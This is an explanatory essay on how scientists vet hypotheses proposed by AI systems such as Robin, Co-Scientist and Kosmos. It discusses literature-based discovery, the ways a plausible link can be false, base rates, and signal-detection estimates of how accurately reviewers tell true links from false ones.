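# Plausible but false links: how people vet scientific hypotheses proposed by AI

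## What reviewers are asked to judge, and the ways a convincing link can be false

Vetting a scientific hypothesis means deciding whether to accept, pursue or reject it before a decisive experiment has been done. Scientists have long vetted one another's ideas in grant panels and peer review. They now also vet ideas from artificial intelligence (AI), chiefly from large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to generate text. Systems built on these models search the literature, propose hypotheses and give reasons for each one. Many of these hypotheses assert a link, which is a relation between two things, such as a drug and a disease. A link is spurious if it does not hold as claimed, even if the argument for it is convincing.

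Vetting matters most where testing is expensive. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts biomedicine with mathematics, where a computer can often check a candidate answer immediately and at almost no cost. A biomedical test takes time and money, and usually answers only part of the question. A laboratory that can test only five of thirty proposed drugs has to choose those five by reviewing the proposals.

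### A glaucoma drug for macular degeneration

FutureHouse, a nonprofit research group in San Francisco, built Robin, a system of several cooperating language-model programs. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave it the name of one disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Robin reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten disease mechanisms. Its top-ranked strategy was to boost phagocytosis, the process by which cells behind the retina swallow and digest debris. Robin then used about 400 papers to list 30 existing drugs that might do this, and wrote a report on each with reasons for and against. A language model ranked the reports by comparing them in pairs, and the scientists tested the top five drugs. Given the results, Robin proposed a second batch, which included ripasudil, a glaucoma drug approved in Japan.

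The case for ripasudil has three steps. The drug blocks an enzyme called rho kinase, blocking rho kinase makes the cells behind the retina swallow more, and more swallowing should help against the disease. Ghareeb and colleagues traced the first rho-kinase suggestion and found that the literature search had included a single paper showing the effect in cells from human donors. Their own tests used a laboratory cell line and fluorescent beads instead of the retinal debris that Robin had recommended. Robin's analysis program put the increase in swallowing at 7.5-fold, while a human analyst got 1.75-fold. In a May 2026 update to *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (2025), Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues added that the work now included validation in cells taken directly from human tissue. Evidence from patients is still missing, and Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence*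 (2026), a press release on the published paper, repeats the researchers' caution that the treatments need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

A reviewer at a foundation that funds eye research, for example, could believe the link, pay for the next test, or drop it. Early reactions show how easily these judgments are confused. Tran, in *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, quotes Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist outside the project, who thought anyone in the field would have recognized the hypothesis as meaningful. Andrew White of FutureHouse welcomed online comments that the idea was obvious in retrospect: "It means that people believe it and it's possible." But people's belief is evidence about plausibility, which is how well a claim fits what a reader already thinks, and a false claim can fit very well.

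### The A–B–C pattern

The reasoning behind ripasudil is older than language models. In 1986 Don Swanson, of the University of Chicago's library school, proposed that dietary fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, a condition in which blood vessels in the fingers clamp shut in the cold. Some papers had reported that fish oil (A) lowers blood viscosity, the thickness of the blood (B). Others had reported that people with Raynaud's (C) tend to have blood that is too thick. No paper connected A with C, and Swanson inferred that link through B. This was the start of literature-based discovery, the practice of proposing new links by joining published findings that no one has yet put together. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, a survey of machine discovery, King (2026) writes that such links stay hidden because no human can read all the relevant papers.

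A program can run the same search in bulk. Preiss, Stevenson and Gaizauskas (2015), in *Exploring relation types for literature-based discovery*, distinguish closed discovery, where the user names both A and C and the program looks for a B, from open discovery, where the user names only one end. Their version stores the literature as a large table, or matrix, M. The entry in row *i* and column *j* counts how often the papers relate term *i* to term *j*. Multiplying the matrix by itself gives entries of the form

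(M²)ᵢⱼ = Σₖ Mᵢₖ Mₖⱼ

An entry here is above zero whenever at least one bridging term *k* has a relation to both *i* and *j*. Now replace every nonzero entry with 1, in M² and in M, and subtract:

norm(M²) − norm(M)

Wherever the answer is 1, the literature contains a bridge between two terms and no direct connection. Those pairs are the proposed links.

Language models do something similar in prose. Announcing a hypothesis-generating system called Co-Scientist, Google DeepMind (2026) says discovery depends on a researcher's ability to "connect disparate facts". Ripasudil, phagocytosis and macular degeneration are an A, a B and a C, with rho kinase as an extra bridge. But the matrix gives reviewers only a pair of terms and some bridges, so they have to work out whether any explanation connects them. A language model also gives them a written explanation with citations.

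Swanson's link did well in its first trial. Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah of Albany Medical College randomly assigned 32 Raynaud's patients to capsules of fish oil or olive oil, and published the results as *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). In the fish-oil group, the median time in the cold before an attack rose from about 31 minutes to about 47 after six weeks. In a letter to a journal, *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, Swanson (1989) took the trial as support for the whole method. But the trial was small and tested only one link, picked out by someone who had read both sets of papers closely. It doesn't show how many other links of the same form would survive a trial.

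### How a link with a good story fails

The pattern does not guarantee its conclusion, because A can be related to B, and B to C, even if A has no effect on C.

Sometimes the bridge between two subjects is a coincidence of wording. When Preiss and colleagues first used their program to rediscover Swanson's link between Raynaud's and fish oil, it connected the two through the terms "patient" and "volunteer helper", not through blood viscosity. Those terms would connect almost any two things in medicine, and the researchers remark that a connection based on such evidence should be discarded. Blood viscosity appeared only after they merged synonyms. With one method of extracting relations, applied to articles from 1960 to 1985, merging synonyms and removing unhelpful categories of term cut the number of proposed pairs from about 1.8 billion to about 224 million. Among that many pairs, plenty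 of bridges will look meaningful by chance alone.

Two things can be correlated because they share a cause, even if neither causes the other. Gray hair and macular degeneration occur in the same people because both come with age. A writer could plausibly connect them through oxidative damage, which researchers have studied in both hair and the retina, but restoring someone's hair color would not help their eyes.

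The two halves of a chain may also hold under different conditions. The Albany team found that fish oil helped patients with primary Raynaud's, which occurs by itself, but not those with secondary Raynaud's, which comes with another disease such as scleroderma. The comparison rests on few patients. Among those with the primary form, attacks could no longer be induced in five of the eleven who took fish oil and one of the nine who took olive oil. The general claim that fish oil helps Raynaud's would therefore be false for patients with the secondary form.

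In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested Co-Scientist's proposal that a compound called KIRA6 would work against acute myeloid leukemia. Halving cell growth took a concentration of 10 nanomolar in one leukemia cell line, 180 in non-leukemic control cells and 1,750 in another leukemia line. If the control cells are any guide, patients whose disease resembled the second leukemia line would need a dose higher than the one that harms healthy cells.

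The direction of an effect matters as much as its conditions. Fish oil thins the blood, and thick blood is associated with Raynaud's, which suggests that fish oil should relieve it. A substance that thickened the blood would also be linked to Raynaud's through blood thickness, but it should make Raynaud's worse. A program that only counts which terms occur together cannot tell these cases apart. Verbs like "modulates" and "is implicated in" can also hide the problem because they leave out the direction.

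A link can also be false because it misreports its source. The review *Assessment of blood fluidity and the development of the microchannel method* covers an experiment in which fish oil made rats' blood flow faster but hardly changed how easily the red cells bend. The effect seemed to come mainly from less clumping of platelets, the cell fragments that form clots. A hypothesis that cited this review as proof that fish oil makes red cells more flexible would be citing a real paper on the right subject that supports nearly the opposite. Small errors of this kind are easy to make and hard to notice. *Eye on AI* (2026), a news article from the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR), reports that "a panel of 30 experts" judged Co-Scientist's leukemia proposals, but the main text of the paper by Gottweis and colleagues says that oncologists received 30 proposals. A reader who trusts the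 news article will think the proposals had far broader endorsement than the main text supports. A source can also be wrong even when it is real and correctly read. Gottweis and colleagues list this among their system's weaknesses, along with its lack of access to negative results, which are the results that would show a link to be false.

Finally, the source may not exist. Suppose the case for ripasudil had cited a forty-patient trial that no one ever ran, listing believable authors and a real journal. Öz (2026), in *Generative AI Could 'Invent' Biological Discoveries That Don't Exist*, warns that AI could convince scientists of a biological effect that is not there, and explains that generative models make new content by learning the common features of existing examples. A reference made up by such a model therefore resembles a real one, and reviewers who don't look it up won't detect it,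 however much they know about eye disease.

### Believing a link and paying to test it

Reviews of hypotheses often merge three questions: whether a link is plausible, whether it is true, and whether it is worth testing. A link can seem plausible to one reader and not to another, regardless of whether it is true. Whether it is worth testing depends on what the test costs and how useful the answer would be. Co-Scientist's default criteria for a good hypothesis are plausibility, novelty, testability and safety. These are sensible criteria for choosing experiments, but a high score on them is not a probability that the hypothesis is true.

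The leukemia experiments show the difference. Oncologists read thirty written proposals and picked five drugs, favoring those that act on several processes tied to relapse. Three of the five suppressed leukemia cells in the laboratory. Pravastatin and dimethyl fumarate did not. Choosing those two was no mistake, because the point of a cheap test is to find out, and Gottweis and colleagues describe theirs as a "reality check" before more expensive studies. (One of the three successes, cerivastatin, is a statin like pravastatin. Any argument from what statins do in general would have fitted both drugs equally well.)

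Reporting pravastatin as a leukemia treatment on the strength of the written case would have been a mistake. The same is true of binimetinib, the most potent of the three successes. It worked against most of the leukemia cell lines at very low concentrations, but an earlier clinical trial had found limited benefit when heavily treated patients took it alone. Co-Scientist proposed using it earlier in the disease, which is a different link and needs its own trial. Gottweis and colleagues say that good reviews from oncologists and strong cell results do not guarantee success in patients.

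A simple rule captures the logic of pursuit. Let *p* be the probability that a link is true, *V* the value of learning that it is, and *K* the cost of the test. Testing pays when

*pV* > *K*

A link that is probably false passes easily if the test is cheap and the disease has no good treatment. Belief has no such discount: a large *V* is a reason to look and adds nothing to *p*. (The rule is rough. It assumes that the test gives a reliable answer, and a result in cultured cells answers only the question about cultured cells.)

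### Measuring a reviewer's accuracy

To measure how well people vet, one needs a set of links whose truth is known from elsewhere, and a count of which ones the reviewers accept. Three shares describe the outcome. The base rate, π, is the share of proposed links that are true before anyone reviews them. The hit rate, H, is the share of true links that reviewers accept. The false acceptance rate, F, is the share of false links that they accept. Every proposed link falls into one of four groups:

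| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| True link | πH | π(1 − H) |
| False link | (1 − π)F | (1 − π)(1 − F) |

H and F each depend on both how well a reviewer tells true links from false ones and how readily the reviewer says yes. For example, a reviewer who accepts every link has a perfect hit rate. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no judgments under uncertainty, measures the two separately. It assumes that each link gives the reviewer some impression of support, and that these impressions follow one bell curve for true links and another for false links, each with a standard deviation of 1. The curve for true links is centered at d′/2 and the curve for false links at −d′/2, so d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between their centers. The reviewer accepts any link whose support exceeds a cutoff, c.

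Write z for the function that turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve: one half becomes 0, larger shares become positive numbers and smaller shares negative ones. The shares of true and false links above the cutoff then satisfy

z(H) = d′/2 − c
z(F) = −d′/2 − c

Subtracting the second line from the first gives discriminability:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Adding the two lines and dividing by −2 gives the decision criterion:

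c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A reviewer with a d′ of zero accepts true and false links at the same rate. A lower c means readier acceptance. (If a reviewer accepts all of the true links or none of the false ones, z is infinite, and researchers have to adjust the counts slightly before they can compute anything.)

The two numbers, d′ and c, separate two effects that a well-written explanation might have. If explanations help reviewers tell true links from false ones, d′ rises. If they make reviewers more willing to accept any link, true or false, z(H) and z(F) rise by the same amount, so c falls and d′ stays the same. One would expect this second pattern from plausibility bias, the tendency to accept a claim because its explanation reads well, beyond what the explanation is worth as evidence.

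Someone who has to act on a list of accepted links wants to know something else: how many of them are true. The answer comes from the "Accepted" column of the table. True links contribute πH and false ones (1 − π)F, so the true share of accepted links is

πH / (πH + (1 − π)F)

In words, it is the accepted true links divided by all the accepted links. The false share of accepted links is whatever remains, (1 − π)F over the same denominator. It is easy to confuse with F, but F is a share of the false links and says nothing about how many of them there were to begin with. Dividing true accepted links by false ones makes the reviewer's contribution plain:

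true : false among accepted links = [π / (1 − π)] × [H / F]

The first bracket is the odds before review, which depend on the system that proposed the links. The second is the reviewer's entire effect on those odds. If H equals F, review does not change the odds. If true links are rare, H must be much larger than F for most of the accepted links to be true. For a given d′ above zero, a stricter cutoff raises H/F but also rejects more true links.

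All of these quantities depend on exactly what the link claims and what accepting it commits people to. "Ripasudil makes cultured retinal cells swallow more beads" and "ripasudil slows dry macular degeneration" have different base rates, and a reviewer may be good at judging one but not the other. The cutoff for saying yes should also be lower when yes means spending a week testing the link than when it means telling patients about it.

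## How many proposed links are true before anyone reviews them

Published figures that could serve as a base rate range from about one in two thousand to nine in ten. Part of the spread comes from differences between the systems, but much of it comes from how each study defines a proposed link and a true one. Literature-based discovery has the longest record.

### Why joining papers yields billions of candidates

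The simplest way to decide that two terms are related is to check whether they occur in the same abstract. An abstract that mentions 20 terms then supplies 190 related pairs, whatever it says about them. Joining these pairs through a shared term produces many more links. A term related to *k* others can connect up to *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs, so if "patient" occurs alongside 10,000 other terms, it alone can produce almost 50 million proposed links.

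Preiss and colleagues counted the candidate pairs that different methods produced from papers published from 2000 to 2005 in Medline, the US National Library of Medicine's database of medical articles. Linking terms that appear in the same abstract produced 14.6 billion pairs, even after the researchers merged synonyms and dropped unhelpful categories of term. Linking terms that appear in the same title produced 787 million. The researchers also tested three programs that analyze grammar and accept a pair only if the text states a relation between the terms, such as "X treats Y". These produced between 74 million and 198 million candidates, at least 98% fewer than the abstract method.

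In a larger study, *Quantifying and filtering knowledge generated by literature based discovery*, Preiss and Stevenson (2017) applied SemRep, one of those programs, to everything in Medline up to the end of 2005. Merging synonyms left 1.05 billion candidate links. Excluding 70 categories of term that an expert had judged unlikely to be useful left 387 million. Their most effective filter then ignored any relation between two terms that were both connected to very many others, on the theory that such terms are too general to explain anything. That left 131 million, or about 2,200 for each starting term. A determined specialist could skim that many for one disease but could not test them.

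### Checking predictions against newer papers

One of the two standard ways to evaluate these lists is to replay a known discovery. For example, researchers give the program only the papers published before Swanson proposed fish oil for Raynaud's and check whether it proposes fish oil. Yetisgen-Yildiz and Pratt, in *Evaluation of Literature-based Discovery Systems*, point out that one correct answer doesn't show whether the hundreds or thousands of other terms on the list are correct. Developers also know which answer they want and can tune their programs to find it. A program can also reach the right answer through meaningless bridging terms. With synonyms merged, Preiss and Stevenson's program connected Raynaud's to fish oil through "operating theatre" and "set of teeth".

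The other method is time-slicing. The program generates links from papers published before a cutoff date, and evaluators count how many appear in papers published afterward. Preiss and Stevenson compared their candidates with about 1.2 million relations that SemRep first found in abstracts from 2006 to 2015.

| Filtering | Candidate pairs | Stated in later papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms merged | 1,049 million | 526,363 | 0.05% |
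| 70 categories of term also removed | 387 million | 268,327 | 0.07% |
| Relations between two highly connected terms also ignored | 131 million | 213,193 | 0.16% |

The best filter tripled the share of candidate pairs that later papers stated, to about one in 600, but it also discarded three fifths of the pairs those papers would state. Longer chains did much worse. When Preiss and Stevenson allowed two bridging terms in a row and merged only synonyms, they gained 2.7 billion candidates but fewer than 8,000 additional matches. The argument for ripasudil also has two bridging terms in a row, though someone who reads the papers can check each step, which this program did not do.

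The true base rate could be higher or lower than 0.16%. Ten years may be too short for anyone to study a true link, and some true links are so obvious that no one publishes them. For these reasons, Preiss and Stevenson expected a low share. Yetisgen-Yildiz and Pratt call the share from time-slicing a lower bound, which would be right only if every match were a genuine discovery.

### Why a match in a later paper does not make a link true

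In their own tests, Yetisgen-Yildiz and Pratt counted a match when a disease and a drug or gene appeared together in newer papers but not in older ones. But a paper can mention a drug and a disease together because it reports that the drug failed, only suggests the drug, or lists it among the patients' other medicines. A proposal can also become its own evidence if the discovery program's users publish it and the evaluators count that publication as a match.

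Requiring a stated relation removes some of these cases, though a paper can state a relation clearly and still be mistaken. The requirement also makes the answer depend heavily on the software used to find the relations. Preiss and colleagues built their list of new relations for 2006 to 2010 with the same three grammar-based programs they were evaluating. Together the programs found 1,964,016 new pairs, but all three found only 4,106 of them.

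Clinical trials are a better test, and researchers have used them to test several of the links that Swanson and his collaborator Neil Smalheiser proposed. The results are less encouraging than those of the fish oil trial.

Swanson proposed in 1988 that magnesium might help with migraine, and two placebo-controlled trials published in 1996 gave the idea mixed support. Peikert and colleagues gave 81 patients magnesium or a placebo for twelve weeks, and by the last four weeks attacks had fallen by 41.6% with magnesium and 15.8% with the placebo. Pfaffenrath and colleagues stopped their trial of 69 patients early, after ten patients in each group had responded. The trials used different magnesium salts, which may explain the different results.

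Trials did not support the proposed link between estrogen and a lower risk or slower progression of Alzheimer's disease. In 2000 Mulnard and colleagues reported that a year of estrogen failed to slow the disease in 120 women who already had it. The Women's Health Initiative Memory Study then tested prevention by giving 4,532 women aged 65 or over either estrogen with progestin or a placebo. Shumaker and colleagues reported in 2003 that 40 women on the hormones had developed dementia, against 21 on the placebo. Earlier studies had found less Alzheimer's among women who took estrogen, but those women also tended to be healthier and better educated, so a common cause likely explains the link.

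The evidence for indomethacin, an anti-inflammatory drug, as a treatment for Alzheimer's also weakened. A small trial in 1993 had looked promising, but in 2008 de Jong and colleagues reported a year-long trial in 51 patients that found no significant slowing of the disease. A trial of that size could miss a modest benefit, so the link is unsupported but not refuted.

Counting fish oil, one of the four links has support from a small trial, one has mixed results, one failed and one lacks good support. Four cases are too few to give a useful percentage, and two people chose these links after reading the papers closely. The Alzheimer's links had also appeared in earlier abstracts, so before replaying them Preiss and colleagues had to delete 25 that mentioned estrogen with Alzheimer's and six that mentioned indomethacin with it. An evaluator who counted later papers mentioning both terms would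 have scored all four links as successes, including estrogen, for which the later papers report harm.

### Language models on time-sliced questions

Xiong, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Reliable Scientific Hypothesis Generation*, used time-slicing to build TruthHypo, a test for language models. In each question, the model is given two things, such as a chemical and a gene, and hypothesizes whether one increases the other, one decreases the other, or there is no relation. The true pairs come from a database of relations extracted from papers. Xiong and colleagues kept only relations that first appeared after the start of 2024 and that more than one paper reported. They also chose models trained on earlier material, because a model could otherwise have learned the answer in training, even if its search tool returned only old papers.

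The tests covered two sizes of Llama 3.1 and two of GPT-4o, all since surpassed, with and without help from older papers and a database of known relations. The lowest accuracy was 40%, for the smaller Llama, and the highest was 67%, for GPT-4o, in both cases with both kinds of help. These figures include correct answers of "no relation", which don't propose a link. The published rates imply that GPT-4o asserted about 1,389 links. Of these, about 1,203 (87%) linked pairs that the later papers also linked, and about 867 (62%) also had the right direction.

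Both percentages depend on the mix of true and false pairs that Xiong and colleagues chose, so neither is a natural base rate. Of the 2,024 pairs, 1,350 are true, so a program that always asserted a link would be right about the pair two thirds of the time. The smallest Llama, working from memory, asserted links for almost every pair, including 98% of the true ones and, by the same arithmetic, about 95% of the false ones. Of the links it asserted, 67% joined true pairs.

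GPT-4o with both aids did discriminate. It asserted a link for 89% of true pairs and about 28% of false ones, so H/F is about 3.2. Suppose that someone gave it pairs of which only one in a hundred was true. The odds would rise from 1:99 to about 3.2:99, and about 3% of its asserted links would join true pairs, instead of 87%. (The false pairs are also only presumed false. The database contains no relation between them, which is the same weak evidence as before.)

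Letting the model choose its own subject is closer to how scientists use these systems. Viviers, de Bruin and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded Frontier Mapping and Agentic Hypothesis Generation in Nanomedicine*, built a program that looks for sparse regions between clusters of papers and asks a language model for hypotheses that would bridge them. They gave it only papers from before a cutoff and compared its best hypotheses with later papers. The program recovered a specific target paper in 10.8% of cases, and 61.0% of its hypotheses reached the right neighborhood of the later literature. So the program can anticipate where a field is going, but a particular hypothesis in the right neighborhood may still be false.

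### The Kosmos audit

Experts can also check what a system has written. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) had experts do this for Kosmos, a system from the developers of Robin. A scientist gives Kosmos a dataset and a broad objective. It then runs for up to twelve hours, repeatedly analyzing the data and searching the literature, and writes reports in which every statement cites either code or a paper.

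Kosmos's developers took 102 statements from three of its reports and sorted them by origin: data analysis, literature, or an interpretation combining the two. Expert scientists tried to reproduce each statement with their own analysis or find support for it in the literature, without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. At first, they could answer "unsure". The developers then reviewed those answers, clarified statements that were badly worded or lacked information, and asked the experts for a definite verdict.

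The experts confirmed 79.4% of the statements overall: 85.5% of those from data analysis, 82.1% of those from the literature and 57.9% of those combining the two. The combined statements are the closest to new hypotheses, since the others mostly report what a dataset or a paper already contains. The percentages are consistent with 47 of 55, 23 of 28 and 11 of 19. Because the combined group is so small, the 95% confidence interval for its rate runs from roughly 36% to 77%.

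The developers chose the three reports and call them "representative" without saying how they picked them. A random sample of all Kosmos's reports would have been more convincing. "Supported" is also a lower standard than true, since an expert can exactly reproduce a correlation that comes from a common cause. Mitchener and colleagues concede that Kosmos tends to make claims that are too strong, and suggest that its interpretations are worse because it treats statistically significant results as scientifically valuable.

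Each discovery in a Kosmos report rests on about 25 claims. At the audited accuracy rate of 79.4%, about five of them would be wrong, and a reader can't tell from the audit whether the conclusion depends on those five.

### A case where every claim can be checked

In *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, Yang and Shi (2026) avoided uncertainty about which hypotheses were true by using two published tables that list how well thousands of neural-network designs and training settings perform. Their models proposed claims of the form "this change helps more when that condition holds", and Yang and Shi checked each one against the tables.

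In the first table, 198 of the 1,740 possible claims are true, or 11.4%. In the second, 41 of 296 are, or 13.9%. When Yang and Shi simply asked the models for ten hypotheses, a far higher share were true. On the first table, Claude Sonnet 5.5 was right 79% of the time, Claude Opus 5.5 87% and GPT-6 Astra 69%. On the second, GPT-6 Astra was right 90% of the time. So recent models can propose mostly true links, at least in a well-documented subject where the claims have a fixed form, but few biomedical questions meet those conditions. The tables also date from 2020 and 2021, and the models had probably learned a good deal about them in training.

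Even here, the number of true claims depended on how truth was defined. For the first table, Yang and Shi required an effect of at least 2 percentage points on each of three image datasets. One claim that the models often proposed had the right direction on all three but counted as false because it missed the threshold on one by 0.07 points. With a threshold of 3 points, only 108 of the 1,740 claims would count as true.

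Asking for novelty can sharply lower the share of proposed claims that are true. Yang and Shi had a program revise the instructions for proposing claims to raise the scores an AI judge gave for novelty and quality. The revised instructions banned two types of claim because experts would find them obvious. These types were the most often true, and the share of true claims fell by 46% to 68%, depending on the model and table. On the second table, the remaining claims were also worse than other claims of the same type. This result comes from a single set of instructions from one run, but the risk applies more generally, since many hypotheses are obvious because they follow from things that are true.

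### What laboratory hit rates leave out

The most impressive figures come from experiments. Co-Scientist's leukemia drugs had a hit rate of three in five, but only after several rounds of selection. The system first debated its own ideas in what AACR calls an "idea tournament", and experts then picked the most promising hypotheses for testing. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a survey, stresses that experts guided the work and decided which experiments to run first.

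Suppose the oncologists chose the five from a list of thirty drugs. At least three of the thirty would then work in cells and at least two would not, so the rate for the whole list could be anything from 10% to 93%. Narrowing that range requires knowing how well the oncologists chose. If they were three times as likely to pick a drug that works as one that doesn't, the 3:2 odds among the chosen drugs imply odds of 1:2 for the whole list, a base rate of one in three. If they chose no better than chance, the base rate is 60%. Five drugs are too few to support either number with confidence.

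Publication is also selective, since a company has little reason to announce a system whose five candidates all failed. The meaning of a hit rate also depends on how easily drugs pass the assay. A rate of 60% would be remarkable if one in a hundred approved drugs suppressed those cells at the same dose, but not if half of them did. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI scientists, explains that an assay shows whether a result occurred but does not test the model's causal explanation for it. Cells may die for a reason unrelated to the proposed mechanism, in which case the drug's effect is real but the mechanistic link is spurious.

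### Estimating the rate for a new system

A direct estimate requires a random sample of proposals, taken before anyone selects the promising ones, and a test that fits the claim. If the leukemia list had held thirty drugs, as supposed above, the team could have also tested five drawn at random from the 25 left over. If one of the five had worked, the best estimate would be that five of the 25 work. Adding the three known successes gives about eight of the thirty, or 27%. When none of *n* random proposals is true, the 95% upper limit on the rate is roughly 3/*n*, so thirty failures out of thirty would still be consistent with a base rate as high as 10%.

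Even a rough estimate of how many proposed links are true is useful, because the share of accepted links that are true depends on it. If a reviewer accepts 80% of true links and 20% of false ones, acceptance multiplies the odds that a link is true by four. If 60% of the proposals are true, 86% of the accepted links will be true. If 10% of the proposals are true, 31% of the accepted links will be. If the proposals come straight from a program that joins terms, and one in 600 is true, fewer than 1% of the accepted links will be.

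## How often expert readers accept false findings

How much vetting improves a list of proposed links depends on the reviewers' hit rate and false acceptance rate. Researchers could measure both directly by asking experts to accept or reject each link on a list proposed by AI, then testing every link, including the rejected ones. In the leukemia experiments with Co-Scientist, no one tested the drugs that the oncologists rejected. If the list held thirty drugs, the oncologists' false acceptance rate could therefore be anything from 7% to 100%.

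Experts' performance on related tasks gives a better idea of how often they accept false findings. In most studies of these tasks, the researchers knew which findings were false because they had written the false ones.

### Choosing between a real result and an altered one

BrainBench tests how well people and language models predict the results of neuroscience experiments. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) built it from 200 abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. Neuroscientists on the team wrote a second version of each abstract that kept the background and methods but changed the result, for example by swapping the roles of two brain regions or turning a decrease into an increase. They also changed any later mention of the result so that the false version didn't contradict itself.

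Each participant read both versions, chose the one they thought was real, and rated their confidence and their expertise on the topic. Of the 202 people who took part, 171 passed checks of their expertise and attention. They gave 1,011 answers, about six each, and 63.4% were correct. Someone who knew the answer for 27% of the pairs and tossed a coin for the rest would get the same score. (With this many answers, the margin of error is about three percentage points either way.)

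Fifteen language models averaged 81.4% on the same pairs, and every one beat the human average. Luo and colleagues calculated the probability each model assigned to the words of each version and counted the more probable version as the model's choice, without asking it any questions. Some of the models were small enough to run on a local computer, and newer ones have long since surpassed them all.

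The experts ranged widely in experience, and doctoral students and people who had not yet started a doctorate gave 40% of the answers. To see whether specialists did better, Luo and colleagues kept only the answers from people in the top fifth of self-rated expertise on the topic in question. Accuracy rose 2.8 points to 66.2%, but only about 200 answers remained, too few to rule out chance as the reason. The data do rule out a large gain, since even the top of the margin of error, about 73%, is well below the models' average.

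Confidence was more informative, because participants were more likely to be right when they were surer of an answer. The same was true of the models. A reviewer's "I'm fairly sure this is wrong" therefore deserves more weight than "I suppose not", but a review form that records only yes or no doesn't capture this difference.

The experts' BrainBench score could overstate or understate how well people vet proposed links. It could be too high because the altered abstracts kept background and methods written with the real result in mind, so a reader could sometimes notice that the false result didn't fit. A language model arguing for a false link writes the whole case to fit that link, which removes the clue. The score could be too low because many of the altered results only reversed the direction of an effect, and in neuroscience both directions are often believable. A list of proposed links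 may contain plenty of nonsense that any specialist would reject at once, and reviewers may have days to look things up.

The real abstracts may also be false. Each reports what one team found, and Luo and colleagues note that a neuroscience study can be noisy and may not replicate. A participant who correctly doubted a fluke result would have lost a point.

### From a test score to a list of accepted links

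BrainBench makes people choose between two versions, but a reviewer usually sees one link and says yes or no. Signal detection theory can convert one kind of score into the other, if the reader picks whichever version gives the stronger impression of support. On average, the real version leads by d′. The lead combines two impressions, each with a standard deviation of 1, so its own standard deviation is √2. The share of correct choices is then

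share correct = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ is the reverse of z: it turns a position on the standard bell curve back into a share. Rounding the experts' score to 63% and solving for d′ gives

d′ = √2 × z(0.63) ≈ 1.414 × 0.332 ≈ 0.47

A reviewer with this d′ and a neutral cutoff (c = 0) accepts about 59% of true links (Φ(0.235)) and about 41% of false ones (Φ(−0.235)).

If this reviewer judged 1,000 proposed links, of which 100 were true, they would accept about 59 of the true links and 369 of the 900 false ones, so 14% of the accepted links would be true. If 500 of the 1,000 were true, 59% of the accepted links would be true. If the list came unfiltered from a program that joins terms, with one true link in 600, about one in 400 of the accepted links would be true.

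A reviewer with such a low d′ can't fix this by being stricter. The table shows the same reviewer's results at three cutoffs.

| Cutoff | True links accepted | False links accepted | True share of accepted links, base rate 10% | True share of accepted links, base rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 91% | 80% | 11% | 53% |
| Neutral | 59% | 41% | 14% | 59% |
| Strict | 21% | 10% | 19% | 68% |

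At a base rate of 10%, the strict reviewer rejects four fifths of the true links, and 81% of the accepted links are still false. Better reviewers would help more, but even the top fifth in BrainBench, who scored 66.2%, would raise the share of accepted links that are true only from 14% to 15%, at the same base rate and with a neutral cutoff.

These figures rest on two large assumptions. The first is that readers' impressions are independent and follow two bell curves of equal width. The two versions of a BrainBench abstract share a topic, method and writing style, so anything about these that makes a reader more or less trusting affects both versions. This effect cancels out when the reader compares them, but not when a reviewer judges links one at a time. If half of the variation in a reader's impressions is shared in this way, the same 63% implies a d′ of only 0.33, with reviewers accepting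 57% of true links and 43% of false ones. The second assumption is that skill at judging neuroscience abstracts carries over to judging proposed links. There is no strong reason to expect an oncologist vetting drugs to have the same d′ as a neuroscientist vetting brain scans, and d′ can vary widely among forecasts in other fields.

### Forecasts that did better, and forecasts that did worse

Some of the best evidence that scientists can recognize false findings comes from replication projects, in which researchers repeat published experiments to see whether they get the same result. In several of these projects, other scientists predicted the results in advance. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four such projects, covering 103 findings in the social and behavioral sciences. The scientists answered surveys and also traded in prediction markets, where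 the price of a bet on a finding rises as more traders expect it to replicate. The markets predicted the outcome correctly for 73% of the findings. If they were equally accurate on findings that replicated and findings that didn't, their d′ would be about 1.2, far above the 0.47 from BrainBench. If 10% of proposed links were true, 23% of the links accepted by a reviewer with that accuracy would be true.

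This comparison overstates how well someone vetting AI hypotheses would do, for three reasons. A market pools the views of many people, while a hypothesis often gets one or two reviewers. The markets also expected more findings to replicate than did, so they leaned toward accepting false ones. Most importantly, the forecasters judged completed experiments. They could see the sample size and the p-value, which measures how surprising the data would be if there were no effect, and Gordon and colleagues found that the p-value was related to whether a finding replicated. An untested link has no p-value, so its reviewers have to rely more on whether the argument makes sense.

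Experts did much worse at forecasting results in AI research. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave people pairs of research ideas and asked which would score better on a set of standard tests. The answers were known from published papers. Experts in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, were right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. Wen and colleagues also trained a language model for the task and connected it to a search tool, and it was right on 64.4% of the same pairs. The comparison was small, so the experts' ability could be somewhat above chance. Taken at face value, though, their d′ was zero, which means their vetting would not improve a list of proposals.

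The evidence available to scientists probably helps explain why they do well with replications and badly with new AI methods. Another reason may be that some of the results that failed to replicate looked surprising or weak from the start, while two competing AI methods usually both have sensible motivations. Hypotheses from a language model are more like the competing methods, since each has a sensible motivation.

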